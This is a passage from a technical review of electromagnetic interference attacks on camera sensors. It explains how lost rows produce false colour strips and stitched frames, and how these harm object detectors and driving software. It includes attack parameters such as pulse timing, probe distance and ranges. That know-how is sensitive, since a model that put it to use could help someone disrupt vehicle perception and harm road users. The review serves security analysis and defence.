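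*Fool the Stoplight* (2025), a study of printed patterns that mislead traffic-light detectors, reviews this work and a later laser study by Bhupathiraju and colleagues. The later study pointed the laser at the traffic light instead of the camera and measured only how software classified the light's colour, not whether it detected the traffic light.

Yan and colleagues also replayed their most successful recordings in a driving simulator. Apollo began to brake or move off within half a second of a false colour change, and in some runs the simulated car drove through a red light and hit other traffic.

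## Lost rows that make the processor misread colours

A colour strip can consist almost entirely of correct readings that the ISP assigns to the wrong colours, unlike stripes from a disturbed power supply or a laser, which contain false readings. *GlitchHiker*, Jiang and colleagues' 2023 study of the link between sensor and processor, showed that interference can cause such a strip by damaging only a few rows.

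Owners of Raspberry Pi cameras, webcams and phones had been reporting purple stripes for almost a decade, and some suspected electromagnetic interference. The team produced similar stripes on purpose, first with an electrostatic gun and then with a radio signal.

### How a damaged row displaces the rows below it

The link sends each bit as the difference between the voltages on two wires, which protects it from disturbances that add the same voltage to both. If the wires carry 0.3 and 0.1 volts, the difference is 0.2, and adding 0.5 volts to both leaves it unchanged. But adding 0.5 volts to the first and 0.8 to the second changes the difference to −0.1, and the receiver reads the opposite bit.

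Jiang and colleagues measured both wires during an attack and found that the interference affected one more than the other. They also held the radiating probe over three parts of the camera system in turn, shielding the other two each time. The strips appeared only when the probe was over the cable, and the Raspberry Pi's log filled with transmission errors.

Changing chosen bits on such a fast link would be hard because, as Jiang and colleagues note in their 2026 survey, faster links demand finer timing from an attacker. Causing a row to be lost takes much less precision, because the receiver discards any row containing an error it can detect but not correct.

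The Raspberry Pi's receiver stores the rows in a memory buffer and uses a write pointer to mark where the next row goes. The pointer moves down one place after a good row but doesn't move after a damaged one, so the next good row overwrites the damaged row and all later rows end up one place too high. The team found this behaviour in the camera driver's source code, and the engineers who wrote the driver confirmed it.

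The table shows what happens if the receiver discards rows 3 and 6.

| Place in the buffer | Row stored there | Colours the sensor measured | Colours the ISP assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | green, red | green, red |
| 2 | 2 | blue, green | blue, green |
| 3 | 4 | blue, green | green, red |
| 4 | 5 | green, red | blue, green |
| 5 | 7 | green, red | green, red |
| 6 | 8 | blue, green | blue, green |

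The strip covers places 3 and 4. The second loss moves the remaining rows up again, so they are two places too high but have the right colours. Without a second loss, the strip would continue towards the bottom of the picture.

An even number of consecutive lost rows causes no strip. If the receiver discards rows 3 and 4, row 5 moves into place 3, where its colours match the pattern the ISP applies there. Whether a strip appears can therefore depend on when the pulse starts. The team normally used 100-microsecond pulses, and the OV5647 sensor reads a row about every 32 microseconds at full resolution, so a pulse may damage three rows or four. *GlitchHiker* does not explain how the team kept the number odd.

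The time between two pulses sets the height of the strip. In one of the paper's examples, a dashboard camera records 30 frames a second and the pulses are 16.6 milliseconds apart. That is about half the duration of a frame, so the strip covers about half the picture.

*A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) tested the row-loss explanation on four sensor models. The researchers displayed 100 photographs on a screen and recorded two clean raw images of each, followed by images with interference. They worked out which rows were missing from the differences between the images, then deleted the same rows from a clean image. The simulated and real images had an average structural similarity (SSIM) of about 0.9, as high as that between two clean images. Deleting rows at random reduced the average to about 0.5.

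The test shows that missing rows account for nearly all of the damage. It does not show that anyone can predict which rows an attack will destroy, because the row positions came from the disturbed images themselves. All four sensors were connected to a Raspberry Pi, so the test reveals little about other receivers.

Other receivers may handle errors differently. In a manual for a family of its processors, Texas Instruments (2022) describes a receiver that continues processing the frame after a checksum error in a row's pixel data. If this receiver also keeps the damaged row in its place, the rows below would keep their correct colours. Jiang and colleagues examined only the Raspberry Pi's software, so for the other cameras they tested, row loss is inferred from how the strips look.

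### What the wrong labels do to a colour

A green surface might have raw readings of R = 80, G = 160 and B = 60. Inside the strip, the ISP treats the green readings as red or blue, so both channels become 160. It treats the red and blue readings as green, and demosaicing averages them to about 70. The surface comes out purple, at roughly (160, 70, 160). With bilinear demosaicing, the green channel varies between 60 and 80 from pixel to pixel, which adds a faint texture.

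In Dubois's formula, moving the mosaic up by one row reverses the sign of every term that alternates between rows. The brightness L does not alternate, so it stays at 115. C1, the balance between green and magenta, changes from 45 to −45. The two copies of C2, the balance between blue and red, now have opposite signs and cancel in bilinear demosaicing.

An object that is brighter or darker than its background in the raw data therefore keeps its outline inside the strip. Its colour is much less reliable, and a red object can look almost the same as a blue one.

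### Why grey surfaces usually turn purple

Jiang and colleagues show the colour change on a ColorChecker, a standard card of coloured squares. In their picture, a green area turns purple and a red one turns green, while the grey squares stay the same. They explain that grey has the same value in all three channels, so swapping the channels makes no difference. That is true of a finished picture, but the receiver loses rows from the raw mosaic, before white balance has equalised the channels for grey.

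The grey surface from the earlier examples has raw readings of (50, 100, 62.5). After one lost row, demosaicing gives about (100, 56, 100), and gains of 2, 1 and 1.6 turn this into (200, 56, 160). With fixed gains, a grey other than black stays grey after a lost row only if its raw channels were already balanced.

The same calculation for other colours also gives different results with and without white balance:

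| Surface | Undisturbed picture | One lost row, channels already balanced | One lost row, gains of 2, 1 and 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 | 200, 56, 160 |
| Green | 80, 160, 60 | 160, 70, 160 | 255, 39, 255 |
| Red | 180, 60, 60 | 60, 120, 60 | 120, 64, 96 |
| Blue | 60, 60, 180 | 60, 120, 60 | 120, 71, 96 |

The ColorChecker picture matches the third column, which suggests that the team swapped the channels of an already balanced image. In the last column, all four surfaces turn purple or dull pink, which is closer to the purple strips that cameras actually produce. Jiang and colleagues attribute the purple to green readings usually being higher than red and blue ones, which is also true for a grey road.

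Colour correction makes the purple stronger. The earlier example matrix converts (200, 56, 160) to about (276, −8, 222), which clipping limits to (255, 0, 222), a vivid magenta.

Automatic white balance can also tint the undamaged part of the picture, as in the earlier example of a band across half the frame. *GlitchHiker*'s camera model uses the same white-balance method as that example. If a strip covers half of a uniformly grey picture, the strip comes out purple (104, 56, 96) and the rest comes out green (52, 100, 60). A camera that takes its gains from earlier, clean frames would show a stronger purple inside the strip and leave the rest grey.

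Liao, Yan and colleagues simulate these strips in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* by applying the swap to finished colour pictures, because most driving datasets contain no raw data. This leaves grey areas grey, so their strips may be too faint on roads, concrete walls and cloudy skies.

### Rows from another frame

Discarding rows leaves the frame too short, but the finished picture still has its full height because the ISP processes the whole buffer when the end-of-frame packet arrives. The Raspberry Pi does not clear the buffer before reusing it, so the rows at the bottom come from an older frame. Jiang and colleagues call this stitching between frames.

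If the receiver loses only one or two rows, the stitching is practically invisible. A longer disturbance can remove some objects and duplicate others. Suppose a picture has 1,000 rows and the receiver discards rows 401 to 700. Rows 701 to 1,000 move up to fill the gap, while the bottom 300 positions still hold rows 701 to 1,000 of an older frame. A pedestrian in the lost rows vanishes, and a car in the bottom rows appears twice, once too high and once where it was in the older frame.

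If interference also destroys the end-of-frame packet, the receiver keeps waiting and writes the first rows of the next frame into the rows still unfilled in the current one. The bottom of a street image could then show sky.

Jiang and colleagues made the stitching more prominent by lengthening the pulse from 1 to 3 milliseconds. In their face-detection examples, the stitching made people disappear from some pictures and reappear in others, but the researchers did not measure how often. They focused on colour strips because those change less of the scene.

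Stitching can happen without an attacker. A post on Nvidia's developer forum, *Orin Nano NVCSI frame misalignment with UYVY camera*, describes a board that marked frames as complete even though they contained parts of two consecutive frames. The join was always about three quarters of the way down the frame.

### Tests on eight cameras

The team tried the attack on three development boards with exposed camera modules and five sealed consumer products: two dashboard cameras, a home surveillance camera, an access-control camera and a Google Pixel phone. They produced colour strips and stitching in all eight. They could also control the position, height and number of the strips by picking up the radio signals the link emits and timing their pulses to match.

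The attack worked from about 8 centimetres on the development boards. It also worked through the casings of the consumer products, but at shorter range, from 7.5 centimetres for one dashboard camera down to 1.5 for the access-control camera. With a directional antenna, the team reached 30 centimetres in tests on a Raspberry Pi with an exposed camera module. The paper's abstract gives a range of up to 30 centimetres for attacks on the eight cameras, but that figure doesn't apply to the sealed products.

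### What the object detectors reported

For the detection test, the team displayed 100 driving pictures from the BDD100K dataset on a monitor and filmed them with a Raspberry Pi camera and the two dashboard cameras. They added one strip to each picture, varying its position and height, and ran four detectors widely used at the time. Each figure below is the average over the three cameras.

| Detector | Any change | Hiding | Creating | Altering |
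|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 82.7% | 69.4% | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| YOLOv4 | 85.7% | 69.4% | 50.9% | 23.4% |
| YOLOv5 | 93.4% | 78.5% | 67.4% | 28.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 98.5% | 91.5% | 80.4% | 42.4% |
| Average | 90.1% | 77.2% | 60.0% | 27.8% |

The camera made little difference, with averages between 89.7% and 90.6%. Altering errors were the rarest. Jiang and colleagues think this may be because such errors require finer changes to the picture.

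These are percentages of attacks, and an attack succeeds if it changes even one object. Suppose a picture has ten objects, each with an independent 16% chance of changing. At least one object changes in about 83% of such pictures, which is close to the result for YOLOv3. A 34% chance per object gives about 98%, close to the result for Faster R-CNN. YOLOv3 may therefore have handled most objects in the strips correctly, despite an attack success rate above 80%.

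The measure also penalises detectors that report many boxes, because each box is another chance for something to change. This may help explain why Faster R-CNN had the worst result here but lost almost no recall under the rainbow-coloured bands. Jiang and colleagues do not report the number of boxes or the confidence cut-off, so their results do not establish that Faster R-CNN is more fragile than YOLO.

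Jiang and colleagues compared the detector's boxes after the attack with its boxes for the original picture, rather than with hand-made labels. If the detector wrongly reported a person in the original and the strip removed that box, the result counts as a successful hiding attack even though the detector's output improved. Two boxes match only if their IoU exceeds 0.5, so a box that shifts sideways by more than a third of its width counts as both a hidden object and a created one.

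It is also unclear whether "original" means a clean photograph of the monitor or the picture file itself. If it means the file, some of the changes may come from filming a screen.

A measure capped at 100% also poorly reflects how harm grows. When Jiang and colleagues increased the number of strips from one to ten in one comparison, the success rate rose only from 93.1% to 97.3%. Ten strips might have hidden many more objects per picture than one, but the rate would hardly show it.

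The team also tested face detection with 100 pictures and a different set of three cameras. Attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time against Facenet and 76.3% against RetinaFace, almost always by making the detector miss faces. Only about 15% of attacks created a false face. This figure can't be compared with the 60% for objects, because the team counted only whether the number of detected faces rose or fell. An attack that hid one face and created another left that number unchanged, so it counted as a failure.

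### How much would have changed without interference

A detector can give different answers for two clean pictures of the same scene, so some of the attacks may have succeeded by chance. Jiang and colleagues report comparing clean pictures with one another for colour, but not for detector results. They took 30 normal and 30 disturbed pictures of each of six scenes. In one scene, the average colour difference was 1.12 for the normal pictures, while the largest under attack was 3.97.

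Other research suggests this missing baseline could be large. In *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Tung, Goel and colleagues (2022) ran four detectors, including Faster R-CNN, on ordinary videos. For objects present in two consecutive frames, often about 0.03 seconds apart, they measured how often the detector either found the object in both frames or missed it in both. This rate ranged from 83.2% to 97.1%, depending on the detector and the video.

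If each picture has ten objects that change independently, a consistency of 97.1% means that at least one object changes in about 25% of clean pairs. At 83.2%, at least one changes in 84% of pairs, slightly more than the success rate against YOLOv3. The 84% figure probably overstates the problem for pictures on a monitor, since people and cameras move in videos. Changes also tend to recur in the same few doubtful objects, so they are not really independent.

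Some variation remains even when nothing moves. In *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating*, Paul, Rao and colleagues (2022) filmed motionless models of cars and people under steady light, without video compression. The number of objects YOLOv5 correctly found still changed by up to 8.7% of the true total from one frame to the next, and by up to 13.0% under a flickering fluorescent lamp. They attribute the remaining changes to small automatic adjustments of exposure and gain.

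Photographs of a monitor can vary in the same way. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) used phones to photograph objects on a screen and found that a classifier's answers sometimes changed between repeated photographs from the same phone. In a separate example, they photographed a water bottle twice, about a second apart, without touching the phone, and the classifier labelled one picture "water bottle" and the other "bubble". Newer systems still have to allow for such lapses. *Albireo* (2026), a video object detection method, keeps a recently confirmed object for up to two frames when the detector misses it.

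The strips almost certainly caused many of the errors in *GlitchHiker*, because a purple band across half the picture is a much larger change than ordinary noise. But the study cannot separate their effect from normal variation. If 40% of clean pairs already differed, interference would need to change only about 71% of pictures to bring the total to 82.7%.

Two clean photographs of each scene, taken just before the attack, would have provided the baseline. For a later re-test in *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) instead reused 85 of the image pairs with human labels and removed by hand the errors they judged unrelated to the interference.

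### Choosing the error and testing in a car

Jiang and colleagues also looked for strips that would cause a particular mistake, whereas the detection test had counted any mistake. They simulated many strips on a recorded picture, chose one that produced the desired error and reproduced it with real interference. In their three examples, the detector missed a truck, detected a person who wasn't there and identified a traffic light as a stop sign. Each time, it made the same error on the simulated picture and the real one.

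They do not report how often this worked. The real colours sometimes differed from the simulated ones because the camera had adjusted its exposure or sensitivity, and they found that these differences could change the detector's output. An attacker would also need to see the camera's pictures and calculate a suitable strip before the scene changed.

The team also attached a small transmitter to the back of a dashboard camera in a vehicle and ran Faster R-CNN on its pictures. In the examples they show, the detector missed cars, detected a person and a train that weren't there, and labelled cars as a truck and a boat. All three kinds of error can therefore occur outside the laboratory, but the team does not report how often the attack succeeded in the vehicle and did not connect the detector to any driving controls.

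## Lost rows on real streets and in simulated driving scenes

*GlitchHiker* filmed driving pictures shown on a monitor and counted an attack as successful if any bounding box changed. Later studies took a camera to a real road, labelled the objects by hand and simulated lost rows in thousands of driving pictures. Detection scores fell in all of these studies, but how far they fell depended heavily on the detector and its training.

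### A camera above a road

In their 2024 street study, Zhang and colleagues put a camera on a bridge over a road where rising gates slowed the traffic. They photographed each scene twice in quick succession, once without interference and once with it, so that the two images would differ little apart from the colour strips. Their probe was about 2 centimetres from the cable between the sensor and the processor. They collected 94 pairs and compared them with 85 pairs from *GlitchHiker*, which were photographed from a screen. At least three annotators labelled the people, cars, trucks and buses in each set, and a majority vote settled disagreements.

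The team tested the two-stage Faster R-CNN, the one-stage YOLOv8, and Co-DETR, a stronger successor to the transformer detector DETR. All three had been trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and did poorly on these scenes even without interference. The team therefore also trained them further, or fine-tuned them, on the clean pictures from each set. Each table cell gives the mAP without strips, then with them.

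| Detector | Pictures | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Road | 16.0% → 10.9% | 67.6% → 50.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Screen | 25.4% → 16.0% | 69.9% → 42.8% |
| YOLOv8 | Road | 26.9% → 21.0% | 68.0% → 31.1% |
| YOLOv8 | Screen | 28.5% → 26.8% | 81.9% → 37.3% |
| Co-DETR | Road | 31.6% → 26.8% | 90.3% → 88.4% |
| Co-DETR | Screen | 32.4% → 31.8% | 89.1% → 87.7% |

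After fine-tuning, the strips reduced YOLOv8's score on the road by more than half, Faster R-CNN's by a quarter and Co-DETR's by only 2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Co-DETR's transformer design protects it.

That explanation is less convincing given the results before fine-tuning, when Co-DETR lost 15% of its road score, YOLOv8 22% and Faster R-CNN 32%. Fine-tuning on clean pictures made Co-DETR and Faster R-CNN less sensitive to the strips and YOLOv8 much more so, although their designs stayed the same.

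The detectors had probably also seen the test scenes before. The study's success rates for the fine-tuned models on the road are 27.66%, 59.57% and 5.32%, which correspond to 26, 56 and 5 pictures out of 94. The team therefore scored all 94 disturbed pictures, and the paper mentions no separate clean pictures for fine-tuning. If each detector trained on the clean version of every test picture, the high clean scores partly reflect memorization. Co-DETR may have found some cars behind the strips because it had already learned where they were, an advantage that a detector in a moving car would not have.

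Before fine-tuning, YOLOv8 lost a larger share of its score on the road than on the screen, while Faster R-CNN lost slightly more on the screen. The screen is only one of several possible reasons for these differences, because the two sets also differ in viewpoint, traffic and strips. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether filming a screen exaggerates the damage.

### Missed regions and false trucks

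Zhang and colleagues also counted the objects that each detector missed or invented in the disturbed pictures. These are the totals over the four classes after fine-tuning:

| Detector | Pictures | Missed objects | False objects | Pictures with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Road | 35 | 3 | 26 of 94 |
| Faster R-CNN | Screen | 39 | 6 | 35 of 85 |
| YOLOv8 | Road | 92 | 38 | 56 of 94 |
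| YOLOv8 | Screen | 94 | 1 | 52 of 85 |
| Co-DETR | Road | 8 | 1 | 5 of 94 |
| Co-DETR | Screen | 6 | 0 | 6 of 85 |

Hiding errors were the most common in every row but one. The exception was Faster R-CNN before fine-tuning, which missed 23 objects on the screen pictures and detected 63 that were not there, 45 of them cars. The study does not count altering errors separately, and each of these would add both a missed object and a false one.

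The team traced some of the objects Faster R-CNN missed to the first of the detector's two stages. In one example, this stage proposed no region around several labelled objects. The second stage classifies only the regions it receives, so it could not detect those objects. Small objects were affected most, and both people and cars looked small from the bridge.

That example shows where the failure can happen but not how often, because the paper gives no count of missing proposals. The problem also seems to depend on training. Before fine-tuning, Faster R-CNN missed 78 cars and 35 people on the road, and afterwards it missed 6 cars and 21 people. Many of the cars may already have been hard for it to recognise from above, so a modest disturbance was enough to make it miss them.

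After fine-tuning, 34 of YOLOv8's 38 false objects on the road were trucks, compared with 12 of 26 before. The team examined one of these false trucks with Grad-CAM, a method that produces a heat map of the image areas that most influenced a network's output. They concluded that YOLOv8 may mistake large disturbed areas for parts of a truck, and they partly blame overfitting, in which a network learns its training pictures too closely. A wide purple band does resemble the side of a truck in being large, flat and rectangular. But a single heat map can't show whether the other 33 false trucks had the same cause, and YOLOv8 reported no false trucks in the screen pictures after fine-tuning.

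The counts leave out errors that the team judged unrelated to the interference and removed by hand. Some correction was necessary, because a strip is not the cause when a detector misses a distant pedestrian in both photographs. However, the paper does not report how many errors the team removed or whether the people doing it knew which detector they were judging. They could have kept an unrelated error if a borderline detection of a car disappeared by chance where a strip crossed it. They could also have removed a related error, because a strip might change a box elsewhere in the picture, for example by altering the camera's white balance.

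Removing chance errors may help explain why the success rates are lower than in *GlitchHiker*. On the 85 screen pairs, Faster R-CNN made at least one error in 76.7% of pictures before fine-tuning, while *GlitchHiker* reported changes in 98.5% of its pictures. The new study also considered only four classes and used human labels, so the gap does not reflect chance errors alone. The paper describes removing chance errors from the error counts but not from mAP, so the drops in mAP probably still include some ordinary variation between two photographs.

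### Deleting rows in software

In their work on a simulation framework, Zhang and colleagues needed an average of 96 seconds to produce a disturbed picture with real interference, but only 0.49 seconds to simulate one.

Their program takes a raw mosaic and a list of rows to delete. It deletes from the bottom up so that the rows above each deletion keep their numbers. It then fills the gap at the bottom, for example with the first rows of the same picture, which stand in for the next frame. Demosaicing turns some of the shifted rows into strips. If the rows are numbered from 0 and the program deletes rows 100, 200, 400 and 500, the strips cover rows 100 to 198 and 398 to 496. Everything below the second strip is four rows too high.

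The labels have to move with the objects. If ten rows disappear above a car, its labelled box must move up by ten rows. This correction matters most for small objects. A box 40 rows high that is 20 rows out of place has an IoU of only 0.33 with the true position, so a correct detection would count as an error.

The earlier comparison of raw images showed that deleting the right rows reproduces most of the damage, but the match is slightly worse after demosaicing. Structural similarity averaged 0.80 between a simulated picture and its real counterpart, 0.87 between two clean pictures, and 0.67 between a real disturbed picture and one with randomly chosen deletions. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Camera-based Smart Systems*, an earlier version of the same paper, attribute the difference to noise. The interference adds faint errors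 to the raw image, which demosaicing turns into coloured dots. The simulation does not include these dots, which were more numerous in pictures with more strips.

The team also ran 11 kinds of object detector on the real and simulated pictures, with an average of 3, 6 or 15 strips. In both sets, mAP fell as the number of strips rose. The differences between the sets were not statistically significant, with p-values from 0.094 to 0.767 against a threshold of 0.05.

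This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because failing to find a difference does not show that two things are equal. The test pooled the scores of very different detectors. If their scores ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and every detector scored 0.03 too high on the simulated pictures, the spread between detectors would easily hide that error. Comparing each detector's score on the real pictures with its own score on the simulated ones would be more sensitive.

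For a larger test, the team simulated between 1 and 20 strips in public photographs. These are finished colour pictures, so a neural network first had to estimate the raw mosaic behind each one. The object detectors, none of them retrained for the strips, gave these results:

| Detector | mAP@0.5, clean → strips | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 0.70 → 0.57 | 19% |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.69 → 0.34 | 51% |
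| DETR | 0.63 → 0.31 | 51% |

DETR is also a transformer, but it lost half its score, so a transformer design alone can't explain Co-DETR's resilience on the road. YOLOv8 had the smallest loss of the three detectors here, but after fine-tuning it had the largest in the street study. This difference and the contradictory results for Faster R-CNN in earlier experiments make any general ranking of detector designs doubtful.

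Other tasks were less affected. Three image classifiers lost 16% to 31% of their accuracy, and three face-recognition programs lost 6% to 22%. Programs that estimate distance from a picture lost at most 1%, though the team warns that its scoring method may understate the damage.

Some of these losses may come from the conversion to raw data. The earlier version of the paper estimates that the conversion alone typically reduces performance by 5% to 20%. Neither version makes clear whether the clean pictures were converted too. If they weren't, the conversion could account for most of YOLOv8's 19% loss but not for DETR's 51%.

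The framework relies mainly on one demosaicing algorithm and leaves out most other ISP stages, including white balance, noise reduction and compression.

### Missing pixels or false colours

A lost row removes part of the scene and makes the ISP misread the colours of the rows below. In *Anti-ESIA*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these two effects. They took 495 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for image classification, and deleted up to half of the rows at random positions. They made one version of each picture with only the rows missing and another that also had the colour strips. They then measured the accuracy of one classifier, the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

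Missing rows alone reduced accuracy moderately, and adding the strips reduced it much further. Kang and colleagues attribute about 74% of the total loss to the strips. As an illustration, suppose a classifier gets 70% of clean pictures right, 65% with rows missing and 50% with both kinds of damage. The strips then account for 15 of the 20 points lost, or 75%.

The calculation assumes that the two kinds of damage add up. Kang and colleagues tested strips only on pictures that already had missing rows. If false colours do more harm when part of the object is also missing, some of the 74% is due to the combination.

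The pictures were also unlike those from most real attacks. According to the paper, 46 deleted rows were 30% of a picture, so the pictures were only about 150 rows high. With that many random deletions, an average of only about two rows remains between one deletion and the next, so the strips are very thin. In a camera picture of 1,080 rows, 15 strips require about 30 lost rows, or 3% of the picture. Missing pixels should matter less there, so the share due to false colour might be even higher than 74%.

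The split could be different again for object detection. A classifier gives the whole picture one label, so it matters little if a dog appears ten rows too high. A detector also has to put its box in the right place, and missing rows shift and shorten the objects in the image.

### Ten thousand driving pictures

In a 2025 paper at the AI conference AAAI, Liao and colleagues studied whether strips do more harm in some driving conditions than in others. They used 10,000 pictures from BDD100K, the dashcam collection that also supplied the pictures for *GlitchHiker*.

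The program works on the finished colour pictures. It divides the rows of a strip into 2×2 blocks and picks one red, two green and one blue value from each, as a Bayer filter would. It then swaps the two rows of each block, so the red position receives a green value, the green position beside it receives the blue value, and the lower row receives the upper row's red and green values. Finally, it demosaics the swapped values to produce the altered strip.

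The swap changes colours but, as described, removes no rows and moves no objects, so the original labels remain correct. However, the pictures do not reproduce the pixel loss that Kang and colleagues measured or the purple tint that real strips give to grey roads.

To check the method, Liao and colleagues reproduced the strips in the 300 disturbed pictures that the simulation framework's team had photographed from a screen. They compared how much mAP fell on the real and simulated pictures for a dozen detectors and found no significant difference, with p-values from 0.373 to 0.950. As with the earlier test, the lack of a significant difference does not show that the effects are equal. Neither team compared its simulation with the 94 pairs from the road.

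For the main experiment, they sorted the driving pictures by weather, type of road and time of day. They divided each group at random into four equal parts, whose pictures each received no strips, 1 to 6 strips (mild), 7 to 12 (moderate) or 13 to 20 (severe). They then ran three networks, HybridNets, A-YOLOM and YOLOP, each of which both detects vehicles and marks every pixel of the road where the car may drive. They scored vehicle detection by mAP@0.5 and road marking by the average IoU between the marked and the correct areas.

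On clear days, for example, HybridNets' detection score fell from 0.755 without strips to 0.647 with mild interference, 0.439 with moderate and 0.250 with severe. Its drivable-area score fell only from 0.908 to 0.790. The table gives the percentage loss in each condition, averaged over the three networks.

| Condition | Pictures | Vehicle detection: mild / moderate / severe | Drivable area: mild / moderate / severe |
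|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5,346 | 14 / 41 / 66 | 2 / 7 / 13 |
| Partly cloudy | 738 | 14 / 45 / 66 | 3 / 8 / 13 |
| Overcast | 1,239 | 10 / 40 / 64 | 2 / 7 / 12 |
| Rain | 738 | 12 / 37 / 56 | 1 / 5 / 11 |
| Snow | 769 | 11 / 34 / 62 | 3 / 8 / 13 |
| Highway | 2,499 | 22 / 53 / 71 | 3 / 8 / 14 |
| City street | 6,112 | 10 / 36 / 59 | 2 / 7 / 13 |
| Residential | 1,253 | 12 / 38 / 61 | 2 / 8 / 13 |
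| Daytime | 5,258 | 13 / 40 / 63 | 2 / 8 / 13 |
| Dawn | 778 | 8 / 44 / 65 | 1 / 7 / 12 |
| Night | 3,929 | 15 / 39 / 64 | 2 / 7 / 12 |

The number of strips mattered far more than the conditions. Among the conditions, road type made the clearest difference. Vehicle detection worsened most on highways at all three levels and least on city streets. Liao and colleagues suggest that cluttered city scenes make a network rely on finer details, which makes it less sensitive to the strips. Another possible explanation is that vehicles on highways are often far away, so they look small in the image. The study did not test either explanation.

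The differences between kinds of weather are less reliable. Liao and colleagues write that strips affected vehicle detection least in snow, but in the table this is true only for moderate interference. Even that result depends on a single score, HybridNets' 0.575. YOLOP scores 0.467 in the same condition, and the two models are within 0.015 of each other in every other condition with moderate interference, so the 0.575 may be a misprint.

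Chance also affects the comparison between clean and disturbed scores, because they come from different pictures. The 738 rainy pictures leave only about 185 for each level. Running the networks on the same pictures with and without strips would have removed this source of error, and in a simulation it would have taken almost no extra effort.

None of the three networks resisted the strips well. YOLOP lost 63% to 65% of its detection score at the severe level, even though it pools information over regions of several sizes, which had helped against other kinds of attack in earlier studies. HybridNets lost about the same, and A-YOLOM lost 61% to 62%.

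The networks do not detect pedestrians, and they merge cars, buses, trucks and trains into one class, "vehicle", so mistaking a bus for a truck does not count as an error in the detection scores. The team also kept boxes with confidence scores as low as 0.001, so the test can count a car as detected even when software with an ordinary cut-off would miss it.

Besides the average score for the drivable area, the team reported two dangerous kinds of error. In one example the network marked the oncoming lane as drivable, and in another the drivable area shrank considerably. The team did not count how often either happened. The average score is a poor guide to such errors. If the correct area covers 100,000 pixels and the network adds 10,000 pixels of the oncoming lane, the IoU for that area is still 0.91, the same as if the network had left out about 9,000 pixels along the kerb.

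### From perception scores to driving

The street study, the simulation framework, the test by Kang and colleagues and the traffic-scene study all report only perception scores. Liao and colleagues leave other sensors and complete vehicles to future work. A missed car leads to a collision only if the software that tracks objects, combines sensors and plans the vehicle's own movements fails to compensate.

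Tracking can bridge short gaps in detection. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves about half a metre between frames at 30 frames a second, so software that keeps tracking an object through two missed frames covers about a metre of travel. But a strip that stays at the same height in every frame can hide the same object for much longer, and the car travels about 14 metres for each second the object is hidden.

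Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the research to tracking in *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, using simulated strips. They studied trackers that carry a description of each object from one frame to the next. This memory reduces the effect of an isolated bad frame, but an error that enters it can persist after the picture has recovered. The trackers can also hold only a limited number of objects, so enough false ones can crowd out the real ones. Bouzidi and colleagues used the tracker's internal calculations to choose the position and height of the strips, which requires far more knowledge than an ordinary attacker would have. They report a fall of up to about 30 points in a standard tracking score, but that maximum covers several kinds of attack, including direct changes to individual pixels.

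In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) traced the effects of simulated strips through to steering and braking. They tested two driving programs, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the simulator CARLA. Both programs combine three cameras with other sensors and directly control the steering, throttle and brakes. Sahu and colleagues disturbed only the camera pictures, so the other sensors still gave correct readings. The simulation ran in a closed loop, so each of the car's actions changed what its cameras recorded next.

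Each drive's score was the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for every offence. A program that finishes the route but hits one vehicle (a factor of 0.6) and runs one red light (0.7) scores 42 out of 100. The largest fall in this score was 99%, but that is the worst result across this attack and two others, blur and false objects added digitally. A low score also doesn't always mean a crash, because a car that stops for good at the start scores close to zero without hitting anything. The tests used a single route of 1,130 metres in heavy traffic.

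Researchers have also tested interference on robot control. The simulation framework paper lists a study of vision-language-action models, which turn pictures and written instructions into movements, in which attack success rates ranged from 0.8% to 84%.

None of these studies injected real interference into a camera on a moving car and traced the errors through tracking and sensor fusion to braking. *GlitchHiker*'s in-vehicle test did not examine any stage after the detector. In the closest comparison, researchers replayed laser recordings to the Apollo software in a simulator.

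Perception scores cannot fill this gap, because even tests of the planning software can be misleading if the car's actions don't change what happens next. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) gives an example, though it does not deal with interference. After retraining on one set of dangerous scenes, the planner DiffusionDrive had the lowest collision rate of the methods compared in tests on fixed recordings. In a closed-loop simulation, however, it collided in 38.8% of cases, slightly more than the 37.5% before retraining.

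## What happens to detection when the image processing is changed

Researchers who injected interference into cameras mostly compared images the ISP had already processed, so how much the ISP contributes to the damage is unknown. Other experiments run the same raw data through different processing, but nearly all of them use clean images, ordinary noise or dim light. The experiments closest to injected interference are a 2021 study that added errors to raw data in software and a 2025 benchmark that simulated sensor damage.

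### Removing stages one at a time

Buckler, Jayasuriya and Sampson (2017), in *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision*, wanted to save power by switching off the parts of the ISP that vision software doesn't need. They wrote a program that turns finished pictures back into approximate raw mosaics and then processes them with any chosen set of stages. They tested five neural networks, including the detector Faster R-CNN, and three older vision programs that don't learn from data. In some experiments they switched off a single stage, and in others they left only one stage on.

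Demosaicing and the tone curve mattered most. Without the tone curve, a program that builds 3D models from photographs found too few features to work. Without demosaicing, the error of a program that tracks motion between frames rose from 0.227 to 0.448. The colour stages mattered much less. With only demosaicing and the tone curve left on, one classifier's error rate rose from 6.3% to 7.2%. Only a program that estimates depth from two cameras also needed noise reduction.

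False colour from interference can still reduce detection accuracy despite these results. Buckler and colleagues retrained each neural network on pictures from the altered pipeline, so it could adapt to a green cast that covered every picture. A strip of false colour covers only part of a picture, adds false edges and can give one car two colours. In Kang and colleagues' test, false colour accounted for about three quarters of the lost accuracy.

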